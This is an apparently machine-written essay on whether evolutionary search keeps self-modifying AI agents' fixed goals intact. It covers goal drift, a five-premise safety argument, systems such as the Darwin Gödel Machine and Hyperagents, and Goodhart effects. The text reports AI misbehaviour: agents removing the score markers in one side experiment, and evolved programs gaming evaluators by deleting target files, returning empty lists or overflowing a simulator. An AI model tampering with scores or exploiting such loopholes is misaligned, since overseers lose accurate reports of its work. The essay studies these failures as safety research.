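# Whether evolutionary search can safely improve an AI system whose goal is fixed in advance

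## Evolutionary search, fixed goals and the argument that they are safe together

In evolutionary search, a program improves a design by making varied copies of it, scoring how well each one performs, and making further copies of those that score well. Engineers have used it since the 1960s, at first on numerical problems and later on schedules, robot controllers and neural networks. Developers now also apply it to AI agents built on language models. Unlike a schedule, an agent pursues goals, and repeated rewriting could change them. Designers might try to prevent this by settling the goal before the search starts and never changing it. Whether this works depends on what exactly stays fixed, and on several claims about scoring, inheritance and control that are easy to confuse with one another.

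### The evolutionary loop

Suppose a team wants a robot that collects waste paper. Its controller, the program that drives it, has two parts. A recogniser rates how likely each object in view is to be waste paper, and a planner steers the robot to the highest-rated object. The recogniser uses two numbers, a weight on crumpled outlines and a weight on whiteness. A third number sets the driving speed. The team lets the search change only these three numbers.

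The evaluator is whatever produces the score. Here it is a simulated room with twenty crumpled white sheets lying among brown boxes and black bags. A controller's score, or fitness, is the number of sheets in the bin after ten minutes. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Generation | Controller | Parent | Outline weight | Whiteness weight | Speed | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
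| 1 | A | none | 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | stays |
| 1 | B | A | 1.0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | goes |
| 1 | C | A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3 | 11 | stays |
| 1 | D | A | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | goes |
| 2 | A | none | 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | goes |
| 2 | C | A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3 | 11 | goes |
| 2 | E | C | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 14 | stays |
| 2 | F | C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4 | 12 | stays |

The search starts from A and makes three variants, each a copy of A with one mutation. B overshoots its targets and D is too slow. C does better than A because the camera can detect whiteness from across the room, while outlines only become clear close up. Selection keeps the two best scorers, A and C. In the second generation, the search makes two variants of C. E ignores outlines altogether, so it no longer slows down to inspect them, and F drives faster. Both outscore A and C and replace them in the population.

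Without inheritance, the search would be repeated guessing. E and F both inherited the whiteness weight that arose only once, in C. A lineage is a variant and all its descendants, and after two generations C's lineage makes up the whole population. Real searches vary each of these steps. Mutations can be random or written by a language model. Some methods combine two parents. Some keep an archive of earlier variants from which they can choose new parents, so A might become a parent again fifty generations later.

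If the evaluator always gives the same controller the same score, the best score in this search can never fall, because old controllers compete with their offspring. It rose from 8 to 11 to 14 and cannot exceed 20. There is a general proof that the best score converges in searches of this kind, provided an optimum exists, but the proof does not cover what the controllers do to earn their scores.

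### Three meanings of "the goal is fixed"

People who call a goal fixed may mean only that the scoring rule never changes, so that each sheet earns one point in every generation. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, by the computer scientist Joel Lehman (2019), describes this as typical practice across AI, where researchers specify a fixed and relatively simple function and the search optimises it. Coevolution is one exception. Its test cases evolve alongside the variants, so the same controller can earn a different score later.

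A designer can also write the goal into the system and bar mutation from that part. GOLEM, a design for self-improving general AI described in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), is an elaborate example. GOLEM can replace both the program that acts and the program that searches for better programs with improved versions. It can hold constant the component that evaluates goals, the component that runs tests, the top-level program and the structure of the stored history. The hoped-for result is "steadfastness", meaning that the system keeps its initial goals while its general intelligence improves radically.

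The designers ultimately care whether the system's behaviour stays directed at the same end as the system changes. This concerns a variant's internal goal, which is what its own decision-making in fact pursues, rather than the intended goal, which is what the designers want it to pursue. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, used "goal drift" to describe a system that begins with one top-level goal, revises its own code step by step, and inadvertently ends up with different goals. In a population, goal drift is a change in the variants' internal goals across generations while the official goal stays the same.

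*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) distinguishes a system that maintains its top-level goals from one that modifies them only at a modest pace. An argument that assumes a goal fixed in advance needs the first kind of system, because slow changes can still add up to a very different goal.

A fixed scoring rule and a protected written goal do not together guarantee constant behaviour. Suppose every paper-collecting controller contains the line "collect waste paper", which mutation cannot change and the planner reads at every step. Controllers A and E contain the same line and were scored by the same rule. But the planner relies on the recogniser to identify waste paper, and the search has been changing the recogniser. In E, it responds only to whiteness. This does no damage in the simulated room, where every white object is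 waste paper, and E's fourteen points are fourteen real sheets in the bin. In an office, E will collect white mugs, unopened envelopes and a signed contract. Controller A scored six points fewer but would leave the contract on the desk.

A person can have the right goal and still make mistakes about which objects fall under it. This differs from having the wrong goal, because someone who throws away a contract by mistake will fetch it back when told. The distinction does not apply to E, which cannot register the correction. Its only test for waste paper is whiteness, and the contract passes. The team protected the words of the goal but left everything that connected them to objects open to mutation. Selection then favoured the change because it raised the score.

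### What counts as safe

A search is safe here if the variant the designers finally accept still pursues the intended goal, both in testing and in actual use, and if the search does no harm while it runs.

The second condition is easy to forget because a perfect score does not guarantee it. Lehman uses the example of a cleaning robot whose score includes a penalty for breaking a vase. The penalty is correct, but the robot has to break a vase during training to learn from it. A safe parent can also produce unsafe offspring. In some robotics tasks, most mutations of a working controller produce degenerate behaviour, some of which could damage the robot. The search has to run these variants before it can reject them, so if it tries ten thousand and accepts one, it has also run 9,999 systems that its designers did not want. In simulation, bad mutations mostly waste time, but in embodied evolution,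 where the variants run on physical machines from the outset, they can do physical damage.

### The argument in five premises

The strongest argument for safety starts with designers who choose a goal and a score and then change neither. It requires five premises.

1. The score measures the goal: a variant scores higher only by serving the intended goal better.
2. What scores highest pursues the goal, so that its internal goal matches the intended one.
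3. Whatever carries the goal inside a variant survives repeated mutation and selection.
4. This still holds when the systems design their own successors.
5. The designers keep control of selection throughout.

Each of the five premises is worth taking seriously, and if all of them are true, the accepted variant pursues the intended goal no matter how long the search ran or how capable the variants became.

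For some goals, a sound score is easy to write. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, otherwise a pessimist on this subject, allowed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that explicit coding might work for a goal as simple as calculating the digits of pi. For messier goals, designers can run the search, look at what went wrong and patch the score, although a patch may allow a different exploit. According to Lehman, this is how practitioners usually deal with the problem.

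A high score suggests the right internal goal because an agent that pursues the goal directs its effort at whatever earns points, while an agent with some other end earns points only where the two coincide. Over a wide enough range of tests, the second agent should lose. Controller E survived because the test was narrow. If the simulated room contained a few white mugs and each one in the bin lost a point, E might well lose to C. This reasoning still has a gap, because the top scorer in a real search is only the best of the variants tried. Lehman notes that a search under a correct objective can still settle on a locally optimal policy that does not match what people value.

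Over many generations, mutation will sometimes damage whatever carries the goal, but a damaged variant should score worse and leave no offspring, so the goal should survive. Natural selection preserves working hearts over millions of generations in much the same way. This argument assumes that the damage lowers the score, which did not happen in E's case.

An AI system that designs its own successors may have a reason to give them its own goal, since a successor with other ends would serve that goal less well. The Gödel machine, a theoretical self-rewriting program due to Jürgen Schmidhuber, applies this reasoning by accepting a change to itself when it can prove that the change increases expected utility. According to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), such a proof has to show that all cumulative future rewrites remain beneficial by the initial utility function, which is "extremely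 hard indeed". Practical systems based on language models therefore replace proof with empirical evaluation, as *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) observes. One such system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Replacing proof with testing weakens the safety argument considerably, because test results are evidence only about situations that resemble the test, while a proof would also cover situations nobody has tried. The argument then depends again on the claims that the score measures the goal and that high scorers pursue it.

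*The Selfish Machine* offers the best defence of the claim about control, comparing AI development to domestication. It responds to the fear that evolution among AI systems will instil drives for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation. On this view, evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees, and the more that intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild. People with foresight choose the selection criteria and can breed for docility, obedience and non-aggression.

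That seems right but incomplete, because a breeder who controls which animals breed does not control how they meet the breeding criterion. Bostrom recounts an experiment in which researchers bred flour beetles for smaller populations. The populations shrank, partly through lower fertility and slower development, as one might have hoped, and partly through increased cannibalism.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power). The premises are not really independent, since a team that loses control of selection probably loses its score as well, so the 59% only illustrates that five plausible claims can be less plausible together than separately. If a premise is false, the search may still end well, but the argument no longer guarantees it. The conclusion also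 covers only the variant that the designers accept. To keep the search harmless while it runs, they must control where the rejected variants run and what those variants can access.

### Early statements of the worry

Bostrom considered evolution while discussing the value-loading problem, his term for the problem of getting an artificial agent to pursue a given value as a final goal. *Superintelligence 20*, the notes of an online reading group on his book, summarizes the optimistic case for evolutionary selection. Humans evolved to have values that humans find desirable, so perhaps it would not be too hard to select digital agents for desirable values.

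Bostrom thought evolutionary search was one of the less promising routes. A powerful search may find a design that satisfies the formal criterion but violates expectations nobody wrote down, and he held that this applies whether the designers want a mind with ordinary human values, a perfectly moral one or a perfectly obedient one. A criterion that captured every dimension of what people want would remove the risk, but writing that criterion is the value-loading problem, so assuming it begs the question. He also saw two dangers in the search itself. Evaluating designs by running them means running the failures too, including designs that do not meet even the formal criterion. And a process that evolves human-like minds in anything like the way nature did could inflict vast suffering on the minds it creates and discards, which he called mind crime.

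A defender of the fixed-goal argument can answer that Bostrom was discussing how to find values, whereas here the goal is already fixed and the search only has to supply capability. This reply works when the goal is something like computing digits of pi. For more complex goals, the circularity returns because the score has to stand in for a goal that nobody has fully written down.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed that difficulty. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 20*, he called understanding contemporary human ethics one of the easier problems facing AI, and one that any system good at manipulating people would have to solve anyway. He proposed naming a set of admirable dead people and telling the system to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One participant in the reading group objected that a system which knows these people through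 books could rewrite the books. Davis's argument is stronger on how to evaluate a system than on how to give it the right goal. A system that understands human morality might be a much better evaluator than a count of paper sheets. Davis found it hard to see what would then stop designers from getting such a system to follow the morality it understands, but he gave little argument for this step from a good score to the right internal goal.

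Lehman took five safety problems from earlier work on machine learning and showed how each arises in evolutionary search. A score can omit harms to bystanders. It can also reward behaviour that misses the objective altogether, which Lehman called reward hacking and is also known as score exploitation. Accurate judgement takes a lot of effort, so designers rely on easier substitutes, and a person who only glances at a room may approve of a robot that hides the mess under a rug. Exploration can do damage before the system learns anything from it. Finally, a controller may meet conditions absent from its training, as E did in the office. Lehman remarked that some work in evolutionary robotics does not check for this, because it tests controllers in the same situations used to train them.

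For nearly all of these, he repeatedly proposed letting people do some of the selecting during the run, instead of using human judgement only in the initial set-up. He said the main obstacle is that the people doing the selecting get bored and tired.

Lehman left open whether evolutionary methods create safety problems that machine learning in general does not have. His five categories came from the study of single learning systems, and they do not include a separate one for goals that change gradually along a lineage. Goertzel had described that kind of change eleven years earlier, in a system that edits its own code, and said he had not worked out how to prevent it.

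## How AI agents are evolved and what each method holds fixed

Goertzel wrote about a hypothetical system. Research groups have since built coding agents that rewrite their own code and are selected based on the results. These systems differ mainly in which parts can change. For each method below, this section describes what mutates, what is scored, what offspring inherit and what the search leaves fixed.

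### Methods from before language models

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised around 1990, evolves programs directly. Mutation replaces a piece of a program, crossover swaps pieces between two parents, and each new program's score comes from running it on test cases. The search cannot change the test cases or the list of operations it builds programs from. Neuroevolution applies the same loop to neural networks. Mutation alters the connection weights and, in the method Stanley and Miikkulainen published in 2002, the wiring as well.

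Population-based training, introduced by Jaderberg and colleagues in 2017, combines evolution with ordinary learning. Several networks train side by side, and periodically a poor performer copies the weights and settings of a better one, then makes small changes to settings such as the learning rate. A network therefore inherits what another has learned, which biological offspring cannot do through their genes. The task and the basic learning rule stay fixed.

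Quality-diversity search keeps the best variant of each kind instead of only the best overall. The designers choose the features that define a kind, and each new variant competes only with variants that share them. Suppose the waste-paper team sorted its controllers by whether they check outlines. The search would keep both controller E, which checks only whiteness, and the best controller that still checks outlines, however well E's descendants scored. This could preserve a safer design that plain selection would discard, but only if the designers sorted by the feature that makes it safer.

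### AlphaEvolve: a language model as the source of mutations

Random edits to a long program usually break it. A language model can propose edits that make sense as code, so several recent systems use one to produce the mutations. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is the best-known example. The user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The system shows a language model earlier programs with their scores, the model writes changes, and the evaluator scores the new program. The system saves promising programs in a database and uses them in later prompts.

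Its results include a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. It also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

The search can change only the marked code. The evaluator, the rest of the program and the language model stay fixed. An evolved scheduling rule plays no part in writing the next one, because the same language model writes every generation.

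### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the variants write their own successors. The search started from a single coding agent, a Python program wrapped around a language model. It had a short prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights were frozen throughout, but everything in the Python program could change, including the prompts, the tools and the order of the agent's steps.

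Each run lasted 80 iterations and produced one new agent per iteration. Each iteration began by selecting a parent from the archive. The selection rule converts an agent's score, the fraction of tasks it solved, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))). It then divides this number by one plus the agent's number of working children to get a weight, and the agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to that weight. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5, or 0.10. A childless agent that solves 40% gets about 0.27, so the search is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker but less explored agent. Every agent has a nonzero chance of selection except one with a perfect score, which is excluded because its score can't improve.

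A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then read the parent's logs from failed tasks and proposed one improvement, phrased like a request to a software engineer. The model worked from fixed instructions to propose changes that would help with any code repository. The parent carried out the request on its own code, and the edited copy became the child.

Testing was done in stages because it was expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues paired with tests, every child first attempted 10 tasks. Those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. A child that solved over 40% of these 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted another 140, for a total of 200. For Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the stages were 10 tasks and then 50 more.

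A child entered the archive if it ran and could still edit a codebase, whatever its score. Only 51.3% of the agents generated on SWE-bench kept this ability. The third premise of the fixed-goal argument relied on damaged variants leaving no offspring, but here weak variants are only unlikely to leave any. Selection is deliberately loose. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents, and a stricter search would have cut off that lineage.

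### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the smaller subset used during the search. The search produced agents with finer control over file editing and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task, then uses a language model to pick the best.

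Two ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes, tested the design. In the first, the original agent wrote every child, so improvements in the variants never helped to produce later variants. The best scores fell to 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot subset. The second removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent. It reached 23.0% and 14.0%, with no improvement on Polyglot. Another version of the method always chose the top-scoring agent as parent, much as the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) does, and reached 39.7% and 30.0%.

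These comparisons support the archive more clearly than they support self-improvement. The full search cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for each of the two main ablations, so some of its advantage may have come from spending more. But luck is unlikely to explain the gain on Polyglot, where three repeated runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well, according to Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) and coverage in The Decoder. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch now rates the benchmark "Flawed". The model was frozen during the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, so it did not memorise anything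 new, but better tools may have helped it use what it had already memorised.

The headline figure also calls for caution because the model that diagnosed failures had access to the benchmark's private tests, though the coding agent did not while solving tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of hard-coded answers. They also tested the agent evolved on SWE-bench on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, where it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. This result is probably better evidence of general improvement than the headline figure.

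The improvements transferred unevenly to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks on that benchmark, against 19.0% for the starting agent. After the same replacement, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8%, only slightly above the starting agent's 35.6%. Some of the evolved code evidently suited particular combinations of model and task.

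The agents did not control the language model, the benchmark, the diagnosis step, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that this separation was weaker in a side experiment on invented tool use, where some agents removed the markers used to compute the score.

### Scoring a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes well will also produce good successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested this and found that the measures earlier systems used to choose parents correlated only weakly (0.27 to 0.44) with the long-run performance of an agent's descendants.

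The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores a parent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The score is the share of tests passed across the whole clade. Suppose every agent takes 60 tests. Agent P passes 30 and its three children pass 10, 12 and 8, so its clade passes 60 of 240, or 25%. Agent Q passes only 20, but its three children pass 30, 34 and 36, so its clade passes 120 of 240, or 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Q as the next parent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour P by about three to one.

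The search draws a plausible success rate for each clade, with wider uncertainty where there is less evidence, and picks the agent with the highest draw. It does this rather than simply take the top clade because a clade with few tests might be better or worse than it looks. It also creates child agents and tests them in separate steps, so an unpromising one need not use up a fixed batch of tests.

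The clade estimate correlated with long-run productivity at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The search reached 56.67% on SWE-bench and used 2.38 times less computing time than the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same comparison. Wang and colleagues also proved that knowing the true long-run value of every clade is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices in this setting. The proof assumes that only the final agent's test performance matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. It therefore covers how efficiently a search can raise a given score, but not whether that score is the right one.

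Mutation and inheritance work as before, with each child receiving an edited copy of its parent's code. But a trait can now spread because it makes descendants better, even if it doesn't help the agent that first carries it. The designers can see the effect on the score but may not know which trait produced it.

Group-Evolving Agents, which Weng and colleagues at UC Santa Barbara introduced in 2026, lets a group of agents reproduce together and share experience, so a new agent can inherit useful discoveries from several branches instead of one. This should make the search more efficient, but it also makes a trait harder to trace, because a reviewer can no longer follow a single line of parents back to its source. As in the earlier systems, the search does not change the benchmark.

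Some self-modifying agents do not use a population. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) groups the population-based systems with Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task and does not have to outscore a rival before changing itself.

### Hyperagents: the improving procedure becomes editable

A fixed diagnosis step written for coding is of little use for other tasks, and an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own program. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the improvement procedure part of the variant. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the scored work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own instructions and methods. The initial meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the codebase.

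Each child inherits both parts. In some runs, the meta agents also built a persistent memory for notes without being told to, so later generations inherited notes as well as code. One note recorded that generation 65 had over-corrected a paper reviewer, which then accepted 94% of submissions. The same note included a plan for the next revision.

The tasks went beyond coding. In one, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. In another, they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Hyperagents' median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot task. The starting agent scored 0 on paper review only because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so part of that gain came from fixing the format. People also rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step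 for each task. That version scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on the robot task, and the difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant.

A transfer test gives stronger evidence that the improving procedure itself got better. The team used hyperagents evolved on those two tasks to produce agents for a third, grading mathematical proofs. With the evolved meta agent alone, the best new agents improved by 0.620 within 50 iterations. With the evolved task agent alone, they improved by 0.100, and with neither, they did not improve. So almost all of the transferable benefit came from how the system modified itself. It is less clear whether such gains keep compounding. After 200 iterations, searches with this head start reached 0.640 and searches without it reached 0.610, again not a significant difference.

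Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations and the rule for choosing parents fixed in their main experiments, partly for safety and to prevent evaluation gaming. In a preliminary experiment, they also let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The agents repeatedly arrived at textbook methods for balancing proven options against untried ones. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule, though none of these differences was significant. Keeping the hand-written rule therefore loses little at present. But the team sees the fixed parts as a limit on self-improvement and suggests making them editable in future work.

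### Evaluators that evolve too

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolve part of the evaluator along with the agents. Their system evolves coding agents together with reviewers that grade the code, and writers of papers or proofs together with agents that judge their work. It divides the run into periods, and a single frozen reviewer grades every agent within each period. At the end of a period, another reviewer can replace it only by doing better against a fixed reference set, such as human decisions to accept or reject code. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because they don't measure the same thing as the new reviewer's scores.

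On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, this search produced an agent that solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. This is strong evidence that a fixed score is not always the best choice. A score written at the start may be a poor guide once the agents have improved beyond what it measures, and a reviewer that also improves can detect qualities that the original tests missed.

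The reference set is still fixed, and it decides which reviewers win. But the reviewer is not fully separate from the coding agent it judges. On DeepSWE, 83% of accepted changes altered code that the two shared. Sharing code made the search efficient because one edit could improve both, but it could also give both the same blind spot, which only the reference set could then reveal.

### What remains outside the search

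| Method | What changes | What earns the score | What the search cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | Program code | Results on test cases | Test cases and permitted operations |
| Neuroevolution | Network weights, sometimes wiring | Performance on a task | Task and scoring rule |
| Population-based training | Training settings and copied weights | Performance during training | Task and basic learning rule |
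| Quality-diversity search | Any chosen design | Beating rivals of the same kind | Scoring rule and definition of each kind |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | The evaluator's numbers | Evaluator, unmarked code and language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Coding tasks solved | Language model, benchmark, diagnosis step, archive and parent choice |
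| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Coding tasks solved, pooled over descendants when choosing parents | Language model, benchmark and search rules |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The agents' code, drawing on shared experience | Coding tasks solved | Benchmark |
| Hyperagents | Task-solving code and improving procedure | Performance on one or more tasks | Language model, evaluator, task data, iteration budget and, in the main experiments, parent choice |
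| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, improving procedure and learned reviewers | Test results and the current reviewer's grades | Reference sets and the program that runs the search and scoring |

Most of these methods fix the goal only in the first of the three senses described earlier, by keeping the scoring rule constant. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets even the scoring rule change between periods. None of the self-modifying agents has a protected statement of its goal like GOLEM's, and they may rewrite their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system, but they did not build one.

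### Evolved tools and evolved agents

A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve takes in facts about jobs and machines and returns an order of preference. If the evaluator is flawed, the rule may waste capacity or starve an important job, and can do so on a large scale. But the rule has no goals, so it cannot adopt other goals as means to them. The second premise of the fixed-goal argument, that the top scorer's internal goal matches the intended one, therefore does not apply. The fourth does not apply either, because the rule designs no successors. The remaining work is mostly ordinary engineering, which means writing a good test and keeping control of the results.

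An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine receives a task, chooses among actions, looks at the outcome and tries something else if the first attempt fails. It makes sense to ask what such a system is trying to achieve, and whether it would pursue the same goal in a situation the benchmark does not contain. Whether a variant chooses its own means over several steps is a better guide to when this question applies than whether it is called an agent. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define an agent as any computable program, which would include the scheduling rule.

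The distinction between evolving a tool and evolving an agent is not sharp, because an evolved tool can become part of an agent. The recogniser in the waste-paper robot has no goals either, but changing it changed what the robot pursued. An evolved file editor inside a coding agent probably does not change what the agent pursues. An evolved prompt, or a memory that defines success for later generations, can affect the goal much more directly.

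Much of what a coding agent does comes from dispositions that its language model acquired in training. The model is frozen in these experiments, so evolution cannot alter those dispositions. This restrains goal drift, possibly more than anything else in these systems, but it also means that the experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if the weights evolved too. The restraint is not permanent, because when an operator replaces the model, as in the transfer experiments, every agent in a lineage acquires new dispositions at once, without any mutation. Zhang and colleagues also propose rewriting the script that trains the model as one extension for later versions.

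## When the score is not quite the goal

The first premise of the fixed-goal argument is that a variant can raise its score only by serving the intended goal better. Few scores satisfy this premise exactly. A small mismatch between score and goal may do little harm or may ruin the search, depending on how many variants compete and what kind of errors the evaluator makes.

### Selecting for errors along with value

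Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law can hold even if nobody cheats, though people often explain it with examples of cheating, such as a school drilling its pupils for the exam. A variant can score high because of real merit or because of an error in its favour, and whoever picks the highest of many scores will tend to get some of both.

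Suppose each variant's score is its real value, meaning how well it serves the intended goal, plus an error. Value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 variants scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Because value and error have the same distribution, the winner's real value is on average half its score, about 2.3, and the rest is error.

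The average variant has a value of 0, so the search has still gained 2.3, though this is less than the 3.24 that a perfect evaluator would have found. Searching longer increases the gain. The best of a million variants scores about 6.9 and has a real value of about 3.4. A worse evaluator reduces the gain. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the best of 1,000 variants scores about 10.2 but has a real value of only about 1.

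If the errors are luck, a second test of the winner will expose them, because its score will fall to about 2.3 on average. But if the evaluator makes the same mistake about a variant every time, the second test will give 4.6 again. Controller E's reliance on whiteness was a flaw of this kind, and repeated tests in the simulated room would never have revealed it. Offspring can also inherit whatever earned the undeserved points, so later generations build on the error as well as the variant's real value.

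### When large errors are not rare enough

A heavy-tailed distribution produces very large errors much more often than a normal distribution, where they almost never occur. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. Then one variant in 1,000 has an error above 10, while only about three in ten million have a real value above 5. A variant that scores above 10 therefore probably has an ordinary real value and a huge error.

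The table shows the average real value of the variants that survive selection under each kind of error. The real values follow the same normal distribution as before.

| Variants kept, by score | Average value with normal errors | Average value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 9.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Top 1.1% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Top 0.11% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 0.0001% | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Stricter selection keeps improving the survivors when errors in the score are normally distributed, but when the errors are heavy-tailed, selecting more strictly beyond a certain point makes the survivors worse, until they are hardly better than variants picked at random.

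Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this is a general pattern. They mainly studied training language models on human feedback, where developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely moving from that point and becoming no more useful. They also proved a version for keeping everything that scores above a threshold, which is closer to evolutionary selection. If value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the survivors returns to the population average as the threshold rises. It instead grows without limit if the error has a sufficiently light tail and value has no upper limit.

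The good result depends heavily on the evaluator's errors being independent of value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the evaluator is right on average at every level of value, but it makes errors only about mediocre variants, those with values between −1 and 1. These errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A variant can then score 10 by having a value of 10, which practically never happens, or by being mediocre and having an error of at least 9, which happens about three times in a million. As the threshold rises, mediocre variants fill the top places. Kwa and colleagues say the average value of these variants approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because the better mediocre variants need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold, but either way it stops rising.

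Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, programs trained to predict what people will approve of. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found no enormous ones. This is some reassurance about one kind of evaluator. But they think error and value are probably not independent in practice, and suggest this is why quality fell in earlier experiments when models trained too hard against a learned reward.

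Many evaluators, including coding benchmarks, have a maximum score. This limits the size of scoring errors, but a useless variant can still reach the maximum, and then no variant that does the task properly can score higher.

### Rare loopholes

Suppose 1 in 10,000 mutations exploits a loophole, a way to earn a top score without doing the task. A designer who inspects 100 random variants beforehand has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But a search that tries 20,000 independent mutations has about an 86% chance of finding the loophole at least once (1 − 0.9999^20,000).

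A search usually has to find a loophole in its score only once for the loophole to spread. If a variant with the loophole leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals, its lineage grows from one member in 1,000 to about half the population in ten generations. A search that always keeps its top scorer will not lose the variant while it has the highest score. A run of 80 variants, the size of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments, could have less than a 1% chance of finding a rare loophole. The same score can therefore work well in a small search and fail in a large one.

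This calculation treats mutations as blind. A language model that reads the code and the earlier scores may find loopholes much more often.

### Stories from digital evolution

Researchers had been running into such loopholes for decades, mostly without publishing them. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked other researchers for first-hand accounts and published 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. The collection shows that loopholes turn up in many unrelated systems, and it records what happened when people tried to close them. It cannot show how often loopholes occur, because it includes only the best stories.

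In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like crawling, but the search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its motion. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved to be tall instead. To close this loophole, he scored how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The search then produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

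GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, exploited loopholes in its tests. When researchers tested whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with target files. One variant deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others, so the scores no longer distinguished working programs from broken ones. Nilsen has studied this kind of interference in experiments on reward tampering.

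The loophole with the most obvious safety implications came from Robert Feldt's 1997 work on braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Controllers scored higher for causing less mechanical stress. The search found controllers whose braking force was so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. These controllers received perfect scores, although the force could have destroyed a real aircraft.

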